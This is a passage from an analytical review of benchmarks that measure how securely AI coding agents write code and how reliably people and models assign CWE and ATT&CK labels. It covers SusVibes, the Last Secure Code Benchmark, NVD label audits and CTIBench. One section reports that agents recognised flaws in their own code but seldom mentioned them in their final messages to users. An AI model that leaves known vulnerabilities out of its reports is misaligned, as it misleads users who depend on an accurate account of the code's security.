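CWEval and BaxBench use invented tasks, which allows control over which weaknesses appear, but the tasks may be unlike the situations in which programmers actually make mistakes. Other benchmarks start from flaws in existing code, such as TOSSS (2026), which builds its tests from CVEs. Such benchmarks tend to over-represent the weaknesses that people find and report.

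SusVibes takes its tasks from the histories of open-source Python projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected more than 20,000 vulnerability fixes and narrowed them down to 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026). ("Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the model's code with little review.) For each task, they went back to the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. A language model wrote a request for that feature, and the coding agent had to implement it. The reference solutions average 175 lines.

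The project's existing tests check whether the new feature works, and the tests that programmers added with the fix check its security. The team ran both sets on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. People then reviewed the security tests, because a test written for one fix may reject another solution that is just as secure.

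Using the open-source scaffolding SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and code that was both functional and secure for 11.8% of tasks, so about one in five of its working solutions was secure. Gemini 3 Pro produced functional and secure code for slightly more tasks, 12.9%, although only 37.1% of its solutions worked. On tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of secure solutions, at 30.4%, compared with 18.3% for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the lowest functional rate in all three scaffoldings tested.

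Zhao and colleagues also found that telling the agent which CWE type to avoid helped only slightly. Claude's joint rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or six more tasks out of 186. In another version, the agent had to pick the relevant types from a list before starting. It picked about seven per task, when usually only one was correct, and still missed the correct type in at least a third of cases. Its joint rate reached 14.5%, but the share of working code fell from 57% to 50%.

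These models are now old. In April 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, listed GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Cursor at 84.9% for functional code and 24.0% for secure code. In OpenAI's Codex, the same model scored 62.6% and 22.4%. The tool made a large difference to whether the code worked but very little to how often it was secure. Endor Labs is a security vendor, so its figures are best treated as a rough indication.

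### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. The tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 are public CVEs, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in Java code at their own companies. The benchmark covers 24 CWE types, including 21 of the 2025 Top 25.

Each vulnerability gives three tasks, in which the agent rewrites the functions that contained the flaw, the complete files, or a larger part of the project. The median number of lines removed is 94, 480 and 2,480 respectively. The agent receives a description of what the missing code should do, with no advice about security. It can build and test the project but can't see the tests that will grade it.

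The team had to rewrite the tests for the public CVEs to attack the running program, because many of the existing ones searched the code for certain text. One accepted a vulnerable program after somebody added a single comment. To find such tests, the team pasted the text of each fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which don't affect how it runs. Any security test that this version passed was unusable.

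The table shows the main results. The fourth column counts a vulnerability only if the agent's code was functional and secure in all three tasks. For the last column, the team added one sentence to the request, asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure in all three tasks | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
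| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by two tasks out of 450, so the table doesn't show which of them writes safer code. DeepSeek's low joint rate comes mostly from code that didn't work. On the 271 tasks that all six models completed, 24.7% of its solutions were secure, close to the two leaders' 27.7%. Kimi K3 had the highest functional rate, but only 17.3% of its solutions to those 271 tasks were secure.

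One of Kimi's failures repeats a mistake that Copilot made in 2021, unsafe loading (CWE-502). The task was to import settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files. Kimi's program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the files with the library's unsafe default loader. Kimi had written 33 checks of its own and had found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, but it never tested the program with a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader and passed.

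The 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written software is vulnerable. As in CyberSecEval, the original programmers' code would fail every task. To make the benchmark hard, the team also favoured CVEs whose fixes touched many lines and files in large projects. Agents would probably do better on a random sample of vulnerabilities, and especially on ordinary programming tasks.

Some tasks may also require the agent to guess the security policy. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory errors, where the defence is usually a check close to the code being written. Across all six models, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks were functional and secure. The rate was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.7% for exposing private information. Avoiding these requires a policy on what the server may fetch or reveal,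 which the task descriptions never include. In one task, all six agents let the server read any file on its disk, whereas the official fix limits it to a single folder.

The team checked that the official fix passes each task's tests. This proves that a solution exists, but not that someone who read only the description would know which files were off limits. A cautious programmer might have asked, but the agents had no human to ask. The agents could still have chosen a restrictive default, so their failures are a fair warning to users who leave such decisions to an agent, but weaker evidence about what the agents know.

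The one-sentence reminder added 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models tested and had little effect on how often their code worked. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently avoid many of the vulnerabilities it had written, since the reminder gave it no specific guidance. Older models gained less from a similar instruction in CWEval, where GPT-4o mini's joint rate for a single attempt rose from 45% to 48% and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 40% to 37%. Even with the reminder, every model failed to produce code that was both working and secure for more than half of the tasks in the newer benchmark.

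Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the study, and its model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave the model an advantage, since it ranked in the middle of the models tested. That ranking is reassuring, but the model could still have had a small advantage, because nobody knows how it would have ranked on tests written by another model.

### Insecure code nearby

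Agents wrote working code less often when they had to replace more of a project, but their code was no less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate was 20.0% when it rewrote single functions and 30.7% when it rewrote more of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function may lead an agent to reproduce the original, vulnerable version.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested the influence of existing code directly by giving agents the same task several times and changing only the security of other code in the project. Their first experiment has 96 backend tasks, made from 24 scenarios in four frameworks and covering seven CWE types. The agent builds a new application in a directory that is empty or already contains up to five others. The new application doesn't depend on the existing ones, and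 the request doesn't mention them.

On average across three agents, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the joint rate by 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty directory, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The effects were modest, but the agents did not need to read the other applications. Neighbours with unrelated weaknesses made little consistent difference. Agents seem to copy specific mistakes that fit their task rather than become careless in general.

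The second experiment uses 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had made a memory error. The agent fills in the missing code while similar code elsewhere in the project is either mostly secure or mostly insecure. On average, five agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was mostly insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 91% to 42%. Newer models were affected too, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pearce and colleagues had seen the same tendency in Copilot, but these agents choose which files to read.

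Because the task stays the same, this design isolates the effect of the surrounding code much better than comparing different projects would. But the 35-point effect applies only where the project contains closely similar code. Of 1,507 candidate vulnerabilities, 804 had a fix confined to one function, and only 253 of those had a sufficiently similar place elsewhere in the project. The team reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand to find the final 20. The average effect over all programming tasks must be smaller. The experiment's functional check is also weak, because it requires only that the project builds.

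Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or asking for secure code in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. Agents apparently relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts.

Sun and colleagues then asked three agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written in the C and C++ tasks. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly vulnerable code in the project 76.5% of the time. Yet in their final messages to the user, the agents seldom mentioned a possible vulnerability, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

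This fits the large effect of the one-sentence reminder, since in both cases the agents knew more about security than their code showed. However, the 69.9% may overstate their ability to spot vulnerabilities, because asking whether code contains bugs invites an agent to find some. The team asked only about vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms a routine review would produce.

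### Weaknesses that the attacks miss

A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a program that withstands every attack in the test may still contain some other flaw. The joint rates above are therefore upper limits on the share of code that is both functional and secure. Wu and colleagues note that one benchmark, SecureAgentBench, also runs a scanner to look for weaknesses its attacks don't cover. This brings back the scanner's false alarms, but it is a sensible addition if the evaluator reports the two results separately.

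One weakness can also prevent a test from reporting another. In one backend scenario, the test for poorly protected login details (CWE-522) doesn't report a problem if the application has already exposed the same data by failing to check who is asking for it (CWE-863). The original tests for these scenarios also stopped at the first type of weakness they found. Stopping there is enough to tell whether a program is vulnerable, but it would make a table of results by CWE number unreliable, so Sun and colleagues split the tests so that each reports one type.

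Some tests run the code without attacking it. Wu and colleagues looked at the scoring code of several benchmarks. In SALLM, a file-deletion test checked for a particular error message but not whether the protected file was still there. A SusVibes test for the web framework Django checked whether the program called a certain protective function. An agent could fail this test by protecting the program another way, or pass it by calling the function and still leave the program vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues revised tests that were too closely tied to one solution, but people had to read every security test to do this.

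Benchmarks scored by running attacks tend to leave out weaknesses that are hard to trigger. SusVibes excludes any flaw that programmers fixed without changing the project's tests. Wu and colleagues listed race conditions (CWE-362), in which the result depends on the exact timing of events, among their priorities for Go, C and C++, but none appears in their final 150 scenarios. An attack on a race condition may work only once in a thousand runs, which makes it a poor basis for a pass or fail. A model could therefore be very bad at avoiding such flaws without this lowering its score.

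Another problem is that some weaknesses do no visible harm during a test, although evaluators can sometimes inspect what the program leaves behind. For example, the backend tests used by Sun and colleagues check whether the application encrypted its stored passwords properly, so an application can fail without any outside attack.

### Too few tasks for each CWE type

Executed tests take a lot of work to build, so most benchmarks have few tasks for each weakness. If a model fails two of six tasks on one CWE type, its failure rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%. If it fails five of six tasks on another type, the interval runs from about 36% to over 99%. The model looks much worse on the second type, but if its true failure rate were the same for both, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time.

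Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 33% would take about 85 tasks for a single type, or roughly 2,000 for 24 types. The Last Secure Code Benchmark has six scenarios on cross-site scripting, and seven of its 24 CWE types have three scenarios or fewer, including three types with only one. Pooling six models on three versions of each scenario gives 108 results for cross-site scripting, but they still concern only six flaws. If one of those flaws is unusually easy to avoid, it will raise the rate for all the models.

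Such rankings deserve little trust. Models did far better on SQL injection than on cross-site scripting in Veracode's scanner-based test, but the order was reversed in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where 24% of working solutions were secure against SQL injection and 35% against cross-site scripting. The two tests used different models, tasks and scoring, and the newer figures rest on eight and six scenarios, so neither result settles which weakness models handle better.

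Comparisons between broad groups are safer. The benchmark has 24 scenarios for memory errors, with a joint rate of 34.3%, and eight for information exposure, with a joint rate of 0.7%. If the two were equally easy to avoid, and all attempts at any one scenario succeeded or failed together, all eight information exposure scenarios would fail only about 3% of the time. The difference is probably real, although it may be due as much to what the task descriptions left out as to the weaknesses themselves.

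## How reliably people and models assign the right entry

Comparisons between weakness types also depend on whether each flaw has the right CWE number. A person or program chooses that number, and also chooses every ATT&CK number in a study of misuse. Two analysts can choose different entries for the same flaw without either being wrong, so it is hard to judge how accurate a set of labels is.

### MITRE's rules for labelling vulnerabilities

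In its *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, MITRE asks people to label a vulnerability by its root cause, the mistake that made it possible. CVE descriptions often focus instead on the result of an attack ("gain privileges") or on who can carry it out ("unauthenticated remote attacker"). Neither phrase names a weakness, whereas "missing authentication" does.

Every CWE entry has a mapping label. "Allowed" entries can be assigned to real vulnerabilities, though some require a careful look at the entry's notes first. People should not use "discouraged" entries and must not use "prohibited" ones. MITRE prefers base and variant entries, accepts a class only if nothing more specific fits, and rules out groupings.

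Discouraged entries are real weaknesses but usually too vague to be useful. One is CWE-20, improper input validation. According to MITRE's note on it, reproduced in a Hugging Face dataset, people commonly misuse it in reports with little information, when a lower-level entry would fit. MITRE also recommends checking a label with a colleague with slightly different skills and experience.

### One bug, three defensible labels

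This fragment of C is supposed to add up a week's temperatures.

```c
int temps[7] = {12, 14, 13, 15, 17, 16, 14};
int total = 0;
for (int day = 0; day <= 7; day++)
    total += temps[day];
```

C numbers the seven values from 0 to 6, but the loop runs to 7, so it also reads whatever is in memory after the last value. This fits both CWE-119, the class for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, and CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, a base entry under CWE-119. The bug occurs because the programmer wrote "<=" instead of "<", which is an off-by-one error (CWE-193). That entry is in a different branch, under Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682). MITRE would discourage using CWE-119 here, although it does describe the bug.

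If a model answers CWE-125, an exact match requires the reference label to be CWE-125 too. A parent match also accepts a reference label directly above or below CWE-125 in the hierarchy. An any-of-several match accepts any answer on a list of acceptable labels for the bug, which in this case has three.

| Reference label | Exact match | Parent match | Any of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-119 | Wrong | Right | Right |
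| CWE-125 | Right | Right | Right |
| CWE-193 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The first two rules can mark the same sensible answer right or wrong depending on which label the reference contains. The third avoids this, but someone has to write the list for every flaw. Looser rules can also reward vagueness. A model that answered CWE-119 for every memory error would pass a parent match on both out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), even if it couldn't distinguish them.

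The CWE-CVE Benchmark's *hierarchical scoring system*, a community proposal, would score answers by their place in the CWE tree. This would help with CWE-119 and CWE-125. But the tree doesn't closely connect either to CWE-193, so an evaluator would also need to record which mistakes commonly lead to which others.

### Disagreement in the National Vulnerability Database

Many reference labels come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisations that issue CVE numbers, often the makers of the affected software, can supply a CWE label, and NIST's analysts can add their own. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the analysts work from public information and that a second team member checks the result. The analysts choose from the simplified list that MITRE used for the Top 25 until 2025. MITRE's *Weaknesses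 for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes this list as incomplete by design.

When nothing on the list fits, the analysts use a placeholder. In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of more than 280,000 CVEs had an invalid or missing CWE label in December 2024. Over a quarter of all CVEs had only a placeholder, and the other invalid labels were entries that MITRE prohibits or discourages. An invalid label doesn't necessarily misdescribe the flaw, and many of these labels predate 2019, when MITRE introduced the two restrictions. Among CVEs submitted since then, 5% had a discouraged entry.

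NIST also publishes comparisons between its own labels and those of particular organisations. *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (NIST, 2026) gives an agreement rate of 59.5% for VulnCheck, a security company, and *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (NIST, 2025) gives 86.4% for CISA. Both rates seem to come from very small samples, because the counts shown with them fit 25 matches out of 42 labels for VulnCheck and 19 out of 22 for CISA. With 42 labels, the true rate for VulnCheck could be anywhere from about 43% to 74%.

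The mismatches also differ in kind. VulnCheck labelled one vulnerability as cross-site scripting, while NIST labelled it as cross-site request forgery, explaining that a more specific entry was available. But cross-site request forgery isn't a narrower form of cross-site scripting. In another case, VulnCheck chose CWE-1282, a hardware weakness, and NIST chose CWE-1284, failure to check a quantity in the input. The numbers differ by one digit, so this may have been a typing error. In other cases, NIST explained that it had associated more CWE entries with the vulnerability than VulnCheck had.

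In a much larger audit, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real mistakes from differences of opinion across 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Their system, CWEAgent, reads a vulnerability's description, the fix and the code, then picks one of the 842 allowed entries. If its choice differs from the NVD label, a second language model judges the difference.

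| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| NVD and CWEAgent chose the same entry | 49.7% |
| The two entries overlap, for instance because one is broader | 25.0% |
| The NVD label is defensible from another point of view | 6.4% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD label | 3.6% |
| The NVD label is right and CWEAgent is wrong | 15.3% |

By these verdicts, the NVD label was right or defensible about 96% of the time. Nong and colleagues report 81%, but their figure leaves out the last row, where CWEAgent was wrong. They report that this share has fallen over the years and take this as a sign of worse labelling. Part of the fall comes from CWEAgent's errors, which rose from 10–13% for vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 2018 to 19% for those published in 2026. The share of contradicted labels also rose, from 1.6% in 2017–2018 to 3.5% in 2024–2026, but it was highest in 2019, at 6.1%.

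People then reviewed the 564 contradicted labels and confirmed that 434 were mistakes, or 2.8% of the whole sample. The true number is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the labels the system had accepted.

A common mistake was to label the consequence instead of the cause. In one case, a program encrypted messages with random numbers that could repeat under the same key, and an attacker could use a repeat to work out an authentication key. NVD labeled this CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which is the consequence. The cause is described by CWE-323, which covers this kind of reuse. A researcher searching for encryption mistakes by CWE number would miss the case.

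Some labels are much more dependable than others. CWEAgent agreed with NVD on 89% of the vulnerabilities that NVD labelled as cross-site scripting, but on only 26% of those labelled as incorrect authorization. Many of the authorization mismatches were CWEAgent's errors, so the low agreement partly reflects how hard this type is to judge. The evidence contradicted 12% of the labels for heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122), more than three times the overall rate. Labels were no better for critical vulnerabilities than for medium-severity ones. Of the facts in a record, the organisation that issued the CVE number best predicted label quality, so researchers could use it to decide which labels to check first.

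### Fewer NIST labels since April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) says it could not clear a backlog that began in 2024, despite analysing nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. It now prioritises vulnerabilities that CISA lists as exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software, such as programs that run with high privileges. NIST's database still lists the rest, but NIST doesn't plan to analyse them, or the backlog from before March 2026, unless somebody asks.

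Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 CVEs published in the first two months of the new policy. NIST had analysed 6,759 of them, about half, and had not scheduled 5,099 (38%) for analysis. Bos published the count on the site of a business that offers to fill in the missing data and so stands to gain from the gap. The count covers analyses, not CWE labels, and some of the CVEs that NIST skipped will have a label from the organisation that reported them.

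NIST does not give a second opinion on the labels for those CVEs. Help Net Security's interview *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) describes CWE labelling as an increasingly integral part of disclosing a vulnerability, so more organisations may now supply labels. The quality of these labels will probably be uneven, given how much it varied between organisations in the audit. Mistakes may also last longer, because NIST used to reanalyse every record that changed after its first analysis but now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects its data.

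A test set of vulnerabilities that NIST analysed in late 2026 will contain more government and critical software than one from 2023. Benchmarks will have to account for this difference, because it alone could change a model's score.

### Models that assign CWE entries

In *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) gave models 1,000 CVE descriptions from 2024 and asked for the CWE number of each. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the NVD label. GPT-4 got 72.0% right, GPT-3.5 67.2%, Gemini 1.5 66.6%, and the two Llama 3 models 65.9% and 44.7%. Most models did better as descriptions got longer, up to about 70 words, and worse on the longest ones. Alam and colleagues suggest that a very long description may match several weaknesses.

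Some of the GPT-4 answers counted as errors against NVD labels were probably defensible. This effect was large in the audit, where CWEAgent would have scored 50% by exact match with NVD, 81% if defensible differences were accepted, and about 85% if it was also credited where the evidence contradicted NVD. Exact match was especially unfair to CWEAgent because it couldn't choose discouraged or prohibited entries, which made up over 16% of the NVD labels.

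Nong and colleagues also tested models on 100 vulnerabilities for which two of the researchers agreed that the NVD label was clearly right. CWEAgent matched the label in 85% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it in 74% with a single prompt, and TreeVul, an older classifier trained on code changes, in 52%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46% with a single prompt, although CWEAgent mainly runs on that model. Gathering more evidence and comparing the candidate entries one at a time therefore improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. These scores are higher than they would be on a random sample of vulnerabilities, because the team had removed the ambiguous cases.

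Several newer benchmarks build on CTIBench or try to improve on it. AthenaBench, which Alam's team published in 2025, removes duplicates and adds new cases from live sources, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026). New cases make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the answers, but they don't make the database's labels more accurate. *CTIConnect* (2025) tests whether models can look up and combine information from CVE, CWE, ATT&CK and other catalogues, which is closer to real work because analysts normally have the catalogue open. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) uses reference answers from security experts and covers more of an analyst's job, from sorting reports to drafting new ones.

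### Reports with several ATT&CK labels

In CTIBench's ATT&CK task, models read a description of a piece of malware and list the techniques it uses. The 60 descriptions come from MITRE's pages. Alam and colleagues report 397 "unique" techniques, but the Enterprise matrix has only about 200, so 397 is more likely to be the total number of labels, which would be between six and seven per description.

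One description concerns Janicab, a program that recorded sound and took screenshots on Apple computers, ran on a schedule, and used a valid developer ID to look trustworthy. MITRE assigns it four techniques. If a model lists three of these and two others, its precision is 3 out of 5 and its recall is 3 out of 4. The task combines the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

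This gives 0.67 for the example. GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the whole task, Llama 3 70B 0.47, Gemini 1.5 0.46 and GPT-3.5 0.31. Answers need only the general technique, not the sub-technique, which makes the task easier than the coding in Anthropic's misuse study. It may also be easier than working from a real incident report, because MITRE wrote its descriptions with ATT&CK in mind.

These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and still judged language models insufficient for a range of such tasks.

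Some descriptions have no single right answer even at the level of tactics. *On the Uses of Large Language Models to Interpret Ambiguous Cyberattack Descriptions* (Fayyazi and Yang, 2023) gives the example of side-loading, in which an attacker gets a legitimate program to load malicious code. ATT&CK placed it under Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. A reader could also reasonably choose Execution, since the attacker's code runs, but ATT&CK didn't list that tactic.

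Fayyazi and Yang collected 618 descriptions from ATT&CK and 177 from CAPEC, an older MITRE catalogue of attack patterns. They compared general chatbots (GPT-3.5 and Bard) with two much smaller models they had trained on the ATT&CK descriptions. They also included 100 film reviews to test whether the chatbots would recognise that no tactic applied. The trained models separated the tactics more sharply, while the chatbots interpreted the descriptions more broadly. Neither approach removed the ambiguity. Only three of the 97 descriptions under Privilege Escalation belonged to that tactic alone, so a test that allowed one answer per description would be largely arbitrary for that tactic.

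### Finding a flaw and naming it

In the CTIBench and CWEAgent tests, the models were told that a vulnerability existed and only had to name its type. A benchmark that uses unlabelled code also tests whether a model can find the flaw. Suppose a model examines 100 programs, each with one flaw. It finds the flaw in 60 and gives the exact CWE number for 36 of those. Its detection rate is 60%, but a benchmark that requires both would report 36%. If its labels for another 15 of the 60 were defensible alternatives, a benchmark that accepted them would report 51%.

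The gap between 60% and 36% matters less to a programmer, who can often repair a flaw without knowing its CWE number, than to a researcher who wants a table of results by weakness. A model can also name the right weakness by guessing. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) accounted for 2,506 of the 15,556 labels in the NVD audit, so a model that answered CWE-79 every time would match 16% of them without reading any code. Evaluators can detect this by reporting results for each weakness and by including safe programs, for which any CWE number is wrong.

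The test data can also contain errors of both kinds. A dataset built from software fixes may label every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up other code at the same time. A model that correctly calls a merely tidied function safe would be marked wrong. If the fix comes with an NVD label, the dataset also inherits any mistake in that label.

### Checking a model's mapping

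Mapping errors affect some results more than others. In a code test that counts every flaw, a wrong CWE number leaves the total unchanged but moves the flaw to another row of the table. Suppose a model labels 80 out-of-bounds writes and 20 out-of-bounds reads, and confuses the two 10% of the time. It will report 74 writes and 26 reads, overstating the number of reads by 30% even though 90% of its labels are correct. If a test counts only the weakness each task targets, a wrong label can turn a failure into a pass.

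In a misuse study, mapping errors can also change the total number of techniques counted, because one action may fit no technique, one or several. If a model interprets descriptions as broadly as GPT-3.5 did, attackers will appear to use more techniques than a stricter annotator would find. Without an agreement rate, readers of Anthropic's study can't tell whether its mapping was broad or strict.

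The usual check is double coding, in which two people label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentages can make the agreement look better than it is, especially for rare techniques. Suppose each coder marks 6 of 100 accounts as lateral movement, roughly the share in Anthropic's study, but they agree on only 3 of them. They still agree on 94 accounts, because both left 91 unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

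κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders marked accounts at random at the same rates, they would agree 88.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the NVD audit's researchers reached a kappa of 0.84 on 100 disputed labels, but they chose among only three verdicts rather than hundreds of entries. For a misuse study, a separate kappa for each important technique would be more useful than one overall figure, but the sample would need extra cases of the rare ones.

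Two people can also agree on the wrong entry. If both read only a short summary that omits the cause of a flaw, they may both label its consequence instead. At least one of them should see the original code or conversation.

A cheaper option is to ask several models. CyberSecAI's *CISA Vulnrichment* describes checking CWE labels with three models from different companies, sorting the answers by how far the models agree, and then having a person review them. This is a good way to decide what to review first, but agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct label than it may seem. CTIBench also included 2,500 multiple-choice questions, and all five models got the same 293 wrong, compared with about 15 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of those questions may simply have been very hard or had a wrong answer key, but models that learned from similar text are also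 likely to share misconceptions. CWE-CVE Benchmark proposes a related check on the answer key itself, which scores how far different reporting organisations agree on each label.

Naming the catalogue's version matters for CWE as well as for ATT&CK because an entry's mapping label, such as "discouraged" or "prohibited", may change over time, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *cwe abstraction*. Şimşek and colleagues found discouraged entries on 5% of CVEs since 2019, while Nong and colleagues found discouraged or prohibited entries in over 16% of the labels they audited. The two samples differ, but a change in MITRE's list could explain part of the gap. If a study also published the evidence behind each CWE label it assigned, others could relabel the flaws under a newer version.
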